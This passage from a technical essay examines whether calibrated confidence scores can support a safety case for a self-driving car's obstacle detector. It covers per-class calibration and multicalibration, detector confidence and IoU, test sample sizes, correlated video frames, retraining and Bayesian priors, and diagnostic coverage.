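The definition of calibration used so far pools "clear" and "obstacle" outputs that have the same confidence. Pooling can hide miscalibration, as Gupta and Ramdas (2021) show in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*. In their example, half the patients receive one diagnosis and half receive another, always with a confidence of 0.6. One diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the other is always right. The average accuracy is 60%, so the pooled calibration error is zero, even though the confidence is wrong for both diagnoses.

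Their remedy is calibration per predicted class, which requires that among predictions of a given label with confidence v, a fraction v are correct. By this definition, the diagnostic model has a calibration error of 0.4. Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version of the problem in an image classifier with ten categories. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy nearly matched the average confidence of 0.545, but accuracy was only about 20% when the classifier predicted one category and about 90% when it predicted another. At confidences above 0.9, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.01 overall but 0.05 for one category.

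If the obstacle detector is calibrated per class, the bound of 1 − t applies separately to its "clear" outputs. Without calibration per class, all the errors could be among the "clear" outputs, and if half of the accepted outputs were "clear", their error rate could be twice the bound. On an ordinary road, nearly all accepted outputs are "clear", so the extra requirement changes little. The constant detector also satisfies it, since it only outputs "clear". *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a stricter definition, which requires the probabilities of all classes to be right jointly. With two labels, this adds nothing to calibration per class. All of these definitions group scenes by the detector's output, whereas a miss rate groups them by what is on the road.

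Pooling can also hide a dangerous subgroup of scenes. Suppose one accepted "clear" in a thousand comes from a scene with a child in the road at dusk. The detector can miss every such child and still meet an error rate of 0.001, provided it makes no other mistakes. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that they missed children more often than adults, by 20 percentage points on average. The gap was wider at night than by day. Children tend to occupy smaller areas of the image, as did the pedestrians the detectors missed. Lane reports that object detectors' confidence scores are also generally less well calibrated at the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the pavement often first appears.

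*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. The constant detector can fail this requirement. If obstacles appear in 0.1% of motorway scenes and 0.9% of city scenes, and the vehicle meets equally many of each, its confidence of 0.995 is wrong for both groups. But a detector that outputs "clear" at 0.999 on motorways and at 0.991 in cities is calibrated in each group, passes a threshold of 0.99, and still misses every obstacle. Finer groups would force it to use more of the image. The developer cannot make "scenes with a pedestrian in the road" a group, because calibration there would require zero confidence in "clear" on every such scene, which would take a perfect detector.

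Miss rates can also differ between groups even when a score is calibrated in each of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated 20,000 people in two groups, with a score calibrated for both. The condition being predicted affected 50% of one group and 30% of the other. At every threshold applied to both groups, the score missed a larger share of cases in the group where the condition was less common. A detector with one threshold for all roads could similarly miss a larger share of obstacles on motorways than in cities.

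Multicalibration is still useful because it gives a separate error bound for each group, but it covers only the groups in the collection, and *Clustered Calibration* (2025) warns that others may go unnoticed. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) points out that a small, poorly calibrated group can contribute little to an error measure weighted by group size, so it also reports the error of the worst group regardless of size. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) takes a more direct approach to pedestrian detection by fixing a confidence threshold and measuring the share of each pedestrian group that the detector misses.

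### Correct outputs that are still hazardous

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) argue in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* that a hazard need not involve a wrong output, as all those discussed so far have. They measure how far a component's output is from a reference, such as the true label, and separately judge whether the output pushes the whole system past a safety limit. They also ask whether the behavior was expected, meaning that the component performs in operation as it did in validation. Combining the two distinctions gives four modes in which a component can contribute to a hazard.

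| Mode | Example | Would a bound on label errors include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping component correctly locates markings that are no longer valid | No |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make a lane boundary seem farther away than it is | Only if the error exceeds the tolerance for a correct output |
| Unexpected and accurate | An unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, as its training rewarded, where the rules of the air require banking right | No |
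| Unexpected with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background | Yes |

In the lane-keeping example, roadworks have removed the old markings, but traces of them are still visible. The training data did not cover this situation. The component finds the old lines, estimates the distance to them accurately, and steers the vehicle into a neighboring lane. If the image is labeled with the positions of the visible lines, the output is correct. A perfect line detector, with a confidence of 1 and an error rate of zero, would also steer the vehicle into the neighboring lane.

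The obstacle detector can fail in this way if its labeling rules are wrong. Suppose the rules classify a plank on the road as debris and reserve "obstacle" for vehicles, people and animals. "Clear" then counts as the correct output for a road with a plank across it, and the vehicle drives on. No confidence threshold prevents this, because the argument from calibration only limits how often the output differs from the label. Smith and colleagues propose other measures, such as adding known dangerous conditions to the training and test data and overriding outputs that would take the system past a safety limit.

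Labels can also be wrong under the dataset's own labeling rules. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that between 18% and 49% of the relevant objects were missing from a dataset's original labels, depending on which objects it counted. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) also found unlabeled objects in samples from four widely used datasets. If the annotator and the detector overlook the same pedestrian, the test counts the detector's "clear" as correct. Calibration measured on such labels therefore shows how well confidence predicts agreement with the annotators.

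Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, came across this assumption when they translated a safety argument into formal logic. Their component draws boxes around pedestrians and enlarges each box to cover the whole person. They assumed that the boxes covered every labeled area in the training data and that the component would behave the same way on the road, but these assumptions did not imply that the boxes would cover the pedestrians. The proof succeeded only after they added the claim that the labels enclose the pedestrians, along with a simple rule about one area containing another.

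### What an object detector's confidence refers to

The obstacle detector in the running example assigns one label to a whole image. Many real detectors instead draw a box around each object they find and attach a confidence to each box. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that in YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of such detectors, this confidence represents the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

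A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that an object has a 50% chance of being present and its box is perfectly placed, that an object is certainly present but its box is badly placed, or that presence and box placement each score about 0.7. The vehicle should respond differently in these cases. If an object is certainly present, the vehicle should brake even though the object's exact position is unclear.

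Checking whether such scores are calibrated requires deciding what they should match. Lane describes two common choices. One compares the score with precision, the share of boxes that match a real object, where a match usually requires an IoU of at least 0.5. The other compares it with a combination of precision and IoU, so that a badly placed box should get a lower score. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) notes that the IoU requirement affects the result, because a box with an IoU of 0.6 is correct if the requirement is 0.5 and wrong if it is 0.75. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) adds that averaging over boxes and averaging over images can give substantially different calibration errors for the same detector. A safety case that calls a detector "calibrated" therefore has to state what the scores were compared with, the IoU requirement and the averaging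 method.

Even a good IoU does not guarantee safety. A box that covers 80% of a pedestrian and nothing else has an IoU of 0.8, but the vehicle may treat the uncovered part of the pedestrian as free space. A box that encloses the whole pedestrian but is twice the pedestrian's size has an IoU of only 0.5, yet a vehicle that stays out of the box can't hit the pedestrian. Cheng and colleagues therefore define a detection as safe only if the predicted box fully contains the labeled one.

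The most serious problem is objects that get no box. A missed object has no score, so no threshold can apply to it. For this reason, *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) calibrates scores against precision, which does not depend on missed objects. Raising the threshold makes the problem worse because it discards more boxes around real obstacles. The running example assumes a confidence in "clear", but a detector of this type gives a confidence only for "obstacle", and the vehicle treats the absence of boxes as "clear".

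Sometimes the detector finds the object and then deletes the box. Detectors usually generate many overlapping boxes and keep the one with the highest score. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) describes how a badly placed box with a high score can displace a well-placed box with a lower one, leaving the object without a valid detection. Scores that ranked the well-placed box higher would prevent this, but a threshold on the final output cannot restore the deleted box.

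Some calibration measures include missed objects. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) describes a definition of calibration as incomplete if it covers only the boxes a detector returns. One of the measures it proposes, as Lane describes it, counts each missed object as a false alarm with a confidence of 1. This penalizes a detector for its misses but combines them with false alarms and badly scaled scores, so a developer can't determine the miss rate from the measure.

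A monitor for the detector is more useful here. *LFA* (2026) trains one to predict whether the detector has missed at least one object in an image. Earlier monitors predicted a measure of average precision, which could mask individual misses. The monitor can give a score even to images in which the detector finds no objects, and the developer can set a threshold on that score. The argument from calibration must then be made again for the monitor's score, and it faces the same objections about rare obstacles and subgroups.

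### Errors of unequal severity

A detector that misses ten plastic bags and one that misses ten pedestrians can have the same error rate and the same calibration error. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, therefore want developers to define faults by their effect on safety. The list of faults should contain "false negative for a pedestrian" and "false negative for a bicycle" instead of "false negative", and "pedestrian mistaken for a car" instead of "bad classification".

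A defender of the calibration argument can accept this and calibrate the probability of the hazardous event itself. The model would output the probability p that a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path, and the developer would choose the threshold based on how bad each mistake is. If hitting a pedestrian is 100,000 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, the vehicle should drive on only when p is below about 0.00001. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) supports this approach in general terms. Decision makers can act on calibrated predictions as though these were the best possible probabilities, whatever losses they assign to different mistakes.

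This is a good reply, and it resolves the opening thought experiment. A constant detector would report p = 0.005 for every scene, far above 0.00001, so the vehicle would always slow down. The detector would be useless, but its output would no longer lead the vehicle to drive into obstacles at full speed.

Calibration is hard to check for such small probabilities. Among a million images with p = 0.00001, about ten would have a pedestrian in the path if the model were calibrated, and about twenty if the true probability were twice as high. Dividing the images equally among ten subgroups would reduce these expected counts to one and two per subgroup, too small a difference to detect reliably. Checking calibration separately for cyclists, animals and fallen cargo multiplies the work again. The analysis in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) likewise requires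 enough examples in every relevant combination of subgroup and confidence range. The labels would also have to be nearly perfect, since a few overlooked pedestrians would noticeably change a count of ten.

Measuring the miss rate itself takes fewer images. If obstacles appear in 0.5% of ordinary scenes, a developer would need a million scenes to get 5,000 with an obstacle, but could instead collect or stage 5,000 scenes that all contain one. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the share of positive cases a classifier finds does not depend on how many negative cases the test set contains. The staged obstacles must resemble those on the road, and the developer still needs a separate estimate of how often the vehicle will encounter obstacles.

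## How much test data the claim needs

Suppose the developer stages 5,000 scenes with an obstacle in the road, and the detector never outputs an accepted "clear". This result supports only an upper bound on the miss rate, and the bound depends mainly on the number of scenes. The miss rate may not be zero, since a detector that misses one obstacle in 10,000 would still have about a 61% chance of no misses in 5,000 scenes.

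### Tests without errors

Let p be the error rate that the safety case has to rule out. If the true rate were exactly p, and the outcomes were independent of each other, the chance of seeing no errors in n samples would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For a confidence level of 95%, this chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing an error rate of 0.001 therefore takes 2,995 samples without an error, and showing a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million. The 5,000 staged scenes would put the miss rate below 0.0006. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.99% only roughly triples the number of samples, to 9,206 for a rate of 0.001, whereas showing a tenfold lower error rate takes ten times as many.

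The same rule applies to whole vehicles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites 275 million miles without a fatality as the distance needed to show, with 95% confidence, that self-driving cars are no deadlier than the average US driver. US roads see roughly one fatality per 100 million miles, so 3/p gives a similar distance.

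Only accepted predictions count towards the accepted error rate, so with a coverage of 0.8 the developer must label about 3,744 images to get 2,995 accepted predictions. The miss rate can be estimated only from scenes with an obstacle. If obstacles appear in 0.5% of scenes, 3,000 ordinary scenes include about 15 with an obstacle, and detecting all 15 only shows that the miss rate is below 18%.

A 95% confidence level means that a detector with an error rate of p or worse would pass such a test at most one time in twenty, not that there is a 95% probability that the error rate is below p.

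### When errors occur

A test that allows no errors often fails good detectors. A detector with a true error rate of 0.0005, half the claimed limit, would pass such a test with 2,995 samples only 22% of the time. The developer can instead plan a larger test that allows k errors. Its required size, from the exact binomial bound, is the smallest n for which a detector with an error rate equal to the claimed limit would make k or fewer errors at most 5% of the time.

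| Errors allowed | Samples needed for 0.001 | Samples needed for one in a million | True error rate that passes the 0.001 test 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3.0 million | 1 in 58,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 4.7 million | 1 in 13,000 |
| 2 | 6,290 | 6.3 million | 1 in 7,700 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 10.5 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 17.0 million | 1 in 2,700 |

Ten errors in 17,000 samples is an observed rate of about 0.0006, and the gap between that and 0.001 allows for luck. The last column shows how the extra data helps the developer. To be fairly sure of passing the smallest test, a detector needs an error rate 58 times lower than the claimed one, but when ten errors are allowed, about 2.7 times lower is enough.

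The developer must choose the size of the test before testing starts. Suppose a developer plans 2,995 samples, sees one error, and continues to 4,740 in the hope of seeing no more. A detector with a true error rate of 0.001 then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

### Why calibration takes more data than an error rate

These tests treat all accepted predictions as one group, but a calibration claim applies separately at every confidence value. By the zero-failure rule, checking just the upper limit on the error rate takes about 3,000 predictions near a confidence of 0.999, 30,000 near 0.9999 and 300,000 near 0.99999, all of them correct.

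Showing calibration also requires a more precise estimate of the error rate than an upper limit provides. For the bound from imperfect calibration to stay within 10% of 0.001, the gap between confidence and accuracy on accepted predictions must be below 0.0001. Measuring an error rate near 0.001 that precisely takes about 380,000 accepted predictions, over a hundred times as many as the zero-failure test needs.

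The usual estimate of calibration error can be too low. The developer sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with the share correct in each bin, so overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. Suppose half the predictions in the top bin have confidence 0.9991 and are always right, while the other half have confidence 0.9999 and are wrong once in a thousand. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.9995, so the bin's estimated calibration error is zero. But raising the confidence threshold to 0.9995 would double the error rate among accepted predictions, from 0.0005 to 0.001.

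Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning never overstates the true calibration error, apart from sampling noise. They also show that for any choice of bins there is a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In an experiment, they recalibrated an image classifier on 20,000 ImageNet images, chose the bins with another 5,000, and measured the calibration error on 25,000 more. With 15 bins, the measured error was about 0.02. With finer bins, they found that the true error was at least twice that.

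Finer bins each contain fewer images, which makes the measured gap noisier. A perfectly calibrated bin with a confidence of 0.9 and 100 images will show a gap of about 0.024 on average by chance. Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology that corrects for this noise. The data it needs grow with the square root of the number of bins instead of the number itself.

Cancellation does no harm if the top bin covers exactly the accepted predictions, but the developer is then simply measuring their error rate.

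Platt scaling and temperature scaling may remain miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Distribution-free binary classification* that neither method can provide a calibration guarantee that holds for every distribution of images and labels and has a margin that shrinks to zero as the calibration data grow. Both methods produce continuous scores, so practically no two images share a score and there is no group in which to count errors. A developer could assume that accuracy changes smoothly with the score, but according to Kumar and colleagues, nobody can verify this in practice.

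A guarantee is possible if the model outputs only a limited number of different values. Histogram binning achieves this by replacing every score with the share of correct predictions in its bin. If the top bin contains no errors, its new confidence is exactly 1, the same problem as with isotonic regression. By the zero-failure rule, a bin with 300 images and no errors supports a confidence of only about 0.99, and 0.999 requires 2,995 error-free images in that bin. Kumar and colleagues propose a compromise that needs less data. It first fits a smooth curve, then replaces each output with the average output in its bin. With 100 bins on ImageNet, this method's calibration error was a fifth of histogram binning's.

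Gupta and colleagues also prove that calibration guarantees and confidence intervals can be converted into each other. If a model is calibrated to within ε, the true share of correct predictions at each score lies within ε of that score. Conversely, a developer who has an interval for the true share at each score can use the midpoints as new, calibrated scores. For a single bin of accepted predictions, a calibration guarantee is a two-sided interval for the error rate, so there is no reason to expect it to need less data than the one-sided bound.

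*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* uses another technique, conformal prediction, which ranks observed errors and takes a high percentile as the bound on the next one. The method repeatedly resamples a bin with replacement, each time computing the gap between the average predicted chance of safety and the share of safe outcomes. The 95th percentile of these gaps becomes the bound. On test data, the bounds contained the error about 96% of the time for the two simulated systems. The bounds were wide even with validation sets of 60,000 samples for the racing car and 90,000 for the balancing task.

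More data would not make this method suitable for rare errors, because its guarantee is relative to the bins already collected. If a bin of 300 images contains no errors, samples drawn from it will contain none either, even though the true error rate could be nearly 1%.

### Calibration as a pass/fail test

Someone still has to decide whether a calibration score is good enough. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) replaces the score with a verdict. Its checks are for numerical forecasts with a stated uncertainty, such as tomorrow's temperature or a robot's position. They are not for classifier scores, but a developer could build a similar test for a classifier. A forecast is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes, and likewise at every other level.

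Valentin makes two changes to the standard test. It rejects only overconfidence, since intervals that are too wide merely make the system cautious. It also allows a tolerance, typically between 0.01 and 0.05. Without one, a large enough test would reject any real model, because none is calibrated exactly. One version of the check accepts a model if, at every level λ:

share of outcomes inside the interval ≥ λ − √(ln(1/α) / 2N) − tolerance

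Here N is the number of forecasts and α is the permitted chance of rejecting an adequate model. Valentin applied the standard and modified tests to a year of daily temperature forecasts. The standard test rejected the forecasts because they were slightly biased, but the modified test, with a tolerance of 0.02, accepted them because their intervals were wide enough. With N = 365 and α = 0.05, the square root is 0.064, so 90% intervals would still have satisfied the rule at that level if they had contained only 82% of the year's outcomes.

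This is a weakness for a safety case. The check treats the model as adequate unless there is strong evidence against it, so a small test is easy to pass. Under the zero-failure rule, a small test is impossible to pass because the detector is presumed inadequate. Suppose a developer applies a one-sided check without tolerance to 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.999. At the 5% level, the detector fails only if it makes two or more errors. If its true error rate is 0.01, ten times what the confidence implies, it still passes 74% of the time. Valentin describes the version with a tolerance as an equivalence test, but a conventional equivalence test starts from the presumption that the difference is too large, which is the presumption a safety case needs.

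The numbers also don't suit a threshold of 0.999, because a tolerance of 0.01 is ten times the claimed error rate. Reducing the square root to 0.001 would take about 1.5 million samples, far more than a binomial test at a single level would need. Valentin's advice to sort forecasts by stated uncertainty and test each bin separately is sound in general, because an average can hide overconfidence at the top of the scale.

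An earlier simulation shows how much data such separate tests need. In the master's thesis *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) generated outcomes from a known distribution, used that same distribution as the model's forecast, and ran a calibration test 100 times for each sample size. Because the forecast was perfect, every failed test was a false alarm.

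| Margin of error | 10 samples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% failed | 82% | 55% | 13% | 0% |
| 10% | 88% failed | 64% | 31% | 2% | 0% |
| 20% | 80% failed | 44% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

With a margin of 10%, the developer needs about 10,000 samples to avoid most false alarms. The thesis also intends the test for subgroups, so testing ten kinds of road would take about 100,000 samples. The simulation doesn't measure how often a bad model passes, which is what an assessor needs to know. Because the margin is relative to the expected frequency, a 10% margin allows a group that should be right 99.9% of the time to be right only 89.9% of the time, which is about a hundred times as many errors as claimed.

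### Video frames are not independent samples

All these sample sizes assume independent outcomes. Suppose the vehicle meets 100 obstacles and records 30 successive images of each, and the detector recognizes the obstacle in all 3,000. The 30 images show the same object in the same light, so a detector that recognizes it in one will probably recognize it in the next. If the outcomes for each obstacle always agree, the test contains only 100 independent samples, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 3%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent samples would give.

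When outcomes for the same obstacle are partly correlated, a common approximation gives the effective sample size as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of images per obstacle and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 images are equivalent to about 194 independent ones, which gives a bound of 1.5%. A developer who has seen no errors cannot estimate ρ from the test, because the results don't show whether errors cluster, so it is safer to count obstacles rather than images.

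Because the vehicle reacts to a sequence of images, a single missed image may rarely matter. That is a reason to define a miss as failing to recognize the obstacle in time, and to count each encounter rather than each image as one sample. The developer still needs about 3,000 encounters.

The samples in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* each come from a separate run of the system, which avoids the problem. Valentin could not use separate runs for a simulated robot that had to be monitored as it moved, and used a sequential test instead. The test multiplies a running score at each step, by more than 1 if the outcome suggests overconfidence and by less than 1 otherwise, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 20. The developer can inspect the score at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. However, the test can be slow. When the robot drifted at twice the baseline rate,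 which its model didn't account for, the alarm went off within 500 steps in only 9 of 20 runs.

### A threshold chosen on the test data

In the original argument, the developer fixed the threshold before looking at the results. A developer who instead tries several thresholds on the test set and reports one that works is more likely to get a pass by chance. Suppose three thresholds accept 2,995, 4,740 and 6,290 of the test images, and the true error rate is 0.001 at each. The developer declares success if the strictest threshold gives no errors, the middle one at most one, or the loosest at most two. The detector would pass each test on its own 5% of the time, but it would pass at least one of the three 9.4% of the time.

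The inflation is modest here because the thresholds share most of their images. With 20 unrelated options, the chance that at least one passes would be 64%. The developer can choose the threshold on one set of images and test it on another, or use a method that corrects for the choice. Splitting the images is simple but leaves fewer for the test. If half of 6,000 labeled predictions went to choosing the threshold, the remaining 3,000 would barely be enough to support the claim, even if none of them were wrong.

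In histogram binning, developers often use the same images to place the bin edges and to compute the share correct in each bin. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove that calibration guarantees can still hold when data is reused this way, and show on credit-default data that splitting the data instead gives significantly worse results. Their proof depends on how this method places the edges, so it does not apply when a developer searches for a confidence threshold with few errors above it.

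### Retraining voids the evidence

Suppose the detector misses two of 3,000 staged obstacles, which bounds its miss rate at 0.0021. The developer adds the two scenes to the training data, retrains the network, and repeats the test. The new network misses none, which appears to lower the bound to 0.001. But it has trained on two of the test scenes, and the developer changed it in response to the test results. Its success on those scenes is weak evidence about how it handles obstacles it hasn't seen. The old bound doesn't apply to the new network either, because retraining may have made it worse on scenes that the old one got right. Each new version therefore needs a new test, and a developer who retrains every month needs about 36,000 fresh obstacle scenes a year.

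The standards are just as strict about conventional software. An annex to IEC 61508 explains how to estimate failure probabilities from past use, but Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, point out that it applies only if the software is completely unchanged. For learned components, they propose a loop in which the developer trains the model, computes a bound on its error rate, and retrains it with more data if the bound is too high. They acknowledge that adding data may break the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution.

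Testing successive versions until one passes also makes a pass by chance more likely, even with fresh test data in every round. If ten versions all have a true error rate of 0.001, each has a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test, and the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

According to Bishop and colleagues, a developer who can show convincingly that a change did not reduce safety can use the old version's record as evidence for the new one, and any error will be on the side of caution. This is hard to show for a neural network, and they warn that repeated repairs to a learned system may leave its failure probability rising and falling without clear improvement.

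### Evidence from before the test

The bounds so far leave out what the developer knew before the test. Simulations, laboratory tests and the record of similar systems may suggest that the detector is good. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence in a prior probability, which is then updated with the test results. The textbook method requires a prior probability for every possible error rate, which hardly anyone can justify. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only one or two prior beliefs and the calculation assumes the worst case for everything else.

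Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the detector's miss rate is at most 0.00001, a hundredth of the claimed limit of 0.001. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above 0.001, where a bad detector is hardest to expose. The odds in favor of the detector are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each obstacle detected multiplies the odds by 0.99999/0.999, so the detector must detect ln(19/9) / ln(0.99999/0.999), or 755, obstacles without a miss. The table shows how this number depends on the assessor's initial belief.

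| Prior confidence in a miss rate of at most 0.00001 | Obstacles without a miss needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 80% | 1,574 |
| 90% | 755 |
| 94% | 195 |
| 95% | 0 |

Bishop and colleagues report a similar reduction for self-driving cars. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target, the required test distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million.

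The saving in test data comes from the prior. The 755 obstacles only raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, and a skeptic who starts at 50% needs almost as many obstacles as the zero-failure rule requires. Establishing the prior by testing, at 90% confidence, would take about 230,000 obstacles without a miss. A prior this strong needs better support than the test it is meant to shorten would provide, and a good development process may not be enough. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle software, despite expensive verification, had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

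The prior could come from a reliability model such as the one in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which estimates the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong in operation. The model divides the possible inputs into small regions, estimates the share of wrong outputs in each from many slightly altered inputs, and weights the regions by how often they occur in use. If a detector is wrong on 0.01% of motorway scenes and 0.5% of city scenes, and 90% of its driving is on motorways and the rest in cities, its overall error rate is 0.059%. A test set with equal numbers of both would give 0.255%.

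Dong and colleagues intend such estimates to supply the prior knowledge that earlier Bayesian work assumed, and they tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle. The estimates are a better basis for a prior than an assessor's intuition, but they depend on the weights and on the assumption that small alterations leave the correct label unchanged. Altered copies of known scenes also provide little evidence about obstacles unlike any in the data.

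Prior evidence is more useful for modest claims. Bishop and colleagues calculate how long a system can be trusted to run without a mishap, given a mishap-free record and a prior probability that it has no dangerous faults. With a prior of 50%, a year without mishaps supports 95% confidence that roughly the next ten weeks will also be free of them. The same confidence in the next hundred years would require a prior of 95%, so the year of operation would add practically nothing. They consider a complete absence of faults plausible only for very simple systems, such as a monitor that brakes for fixed obstacles. For self-driving cars in traffic, they replace this with a very low failure probability. That works for the early period of operation, but a single mishap in that period would wipe out the confidence gained.

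## Measuring errors above the threshold without relying on calibration

The main alternative to arguing from calibration is to treat the confidence as a ranking, fix a threshold, and measure the errors above it. For example, a developer with 3,000 fresh, independent predictions above the threshold can count the wrong ones and compute a binomial bound on the error rate. The calculation uses only the fact that each prediction passed the threshold, not the value of its confidence, so the scores need not be probabilities.

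### Ranking without calibration, and the reverse

This works only if the score ranks right predictions above wrong ones. A score can do that without being calibrated, as Jaeger and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical classifier. The table starts with the earlier detector that reports 0.97 on every image and adds three others, all of them right on 970 of 1,000 images.

| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error | Best result a threshold can give |
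|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | Accept all 1,000 with 30 errors, or none |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.37 | Accept all 1,000 with 30 errors, or none |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Accept 970 with no errors |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Accept 970 with no errors |

The detector that reports 0.60 when right and 0.55 when wrong has the worst calibration error in the table, but a threshold of 0.58 removes all its errors. The usual raw score, which is the highest output of the network's final "softmax" step, could not produce the last row, because with two labels it is never below 0.5.

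Jaeger and colleagues ask what guarantee a practitioner could derive from an ECE of 0.11, and then set a threshold without using calibration. Their network sorted small photographs into 100 categories, and the threshold was meant to keep the error rate among accepted predictions at or below 15%. On new images from the same source, the error rate exceeded 15% by a negligible amount, if at all. The guarantee began to fail on corrupted images, as a calibration guarantee also can.

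Rounding can also break a ranking. Computers usually store softmax scores with 32 bits, so very high scores round to exactly 1 and become ties. For one accurate network in the same study, rounding affected 82% of predictions on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. The chance that a right prediction outranked a wrong one fell from 95% to 86%. The ties are among the highest scores, where a strict threshold is set. Calculating with 64 bits, or dividing the network's outputs by a temperature before the softmax step, largely avoids these ties.

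### Remaining error and lost availability

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning with Safety-Related Metrics*, compared confidence scores by the errors that remain above a threshold. They pair the remaining error rate with a remaining accuracy rate, the share of all inputs on which the prediction is accepted and correct. The two rates add up to coverage, and the remaining accuracy rate shows how much lowering the remaining error rate reduces availability.

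The experiments used small networks and three public datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and 43 classes of German traffic signs. Henne and colleagues computed both rates at thresholds up to 0.995. On the digits, the best method cut the remaining error rate from 0.3% to below 0.1% while rejecting few correct predictions, although differences this small depended on a handful of images. On CIFAR-10, the remaining error rate fell from almost 12% to 2% if the developer accepted a remaining accuracy rate of 75%. Coverage is then 77%, and about 2.6% of accepted predictions are wrong. The threshold removed about 10 percentage points of wrong predictions, but also 13 points of correct ones.

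*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) describes a wrapper around the classifier that changes the type of failure, turning wrong outputs into missing ones, which the rest of the system can notice and handle. In the CIFAR-10 case, an ideal wrapper would withhold only the wrong outputs, about 12% of the total, instead of 23%.

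In the CIFAR-10 results, one method ranked predictions well despite poor calibration. It trains the network to output its own confidence as an extra value. This confidence was often low for correct predictions, but the method still came second of five on the trade-off between the two rates.

It is less clear whether such methods are worth the effort. Henne and colleagues found that all four alternatives beat the plain softmax score in almost all cases. Jaeger and colleagues later tested more methods on more datasets and kinds of disturbance, and no method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across the whole range. The developer of the obstacle detector should probably start with the softmax score and try alternatives only if it ranks badly.

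### Diagnostic coverage

Aravantinos and Schlicht reach a similar position from safety engineering. They imagine two detectors that find the same pedestrian but report different uncertainties. Deciding which detector is right is very hard because the uncertainty of a single prediction has no ground truth. They argue that safety work can drop the question, because a fault is either present or absent and uncertainty matters only as a way of detecting it. They would measure the threshold's diagnostic coverage, the share of faults it catches. The term comes from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles.

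Engineers mostly use diagnostic mechanisms against random hardware failures, whereas software fails systematically. Aravantinos and Schlicht think it is reasonable to apply these mechanisms to neural networks too, because a network may detect a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in a slightly shifted copy. The network is deterministic, but nobody can predict which small changes will cause a miss, just as nobody can track the state of every atom in a chip.

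Diagnostic coverage connects to the earlier quantities in a simple way:

remaining error rate = error rate without a threshold × (1 − diagnostic coverage)

If the detector labels 100 of 5,000 staged obstacles "clear" and 80 of those labels fall below the threshold, diagnostic coverage is 80%. The other 20 obstacles go undetected, a miss rate of 0.4%.

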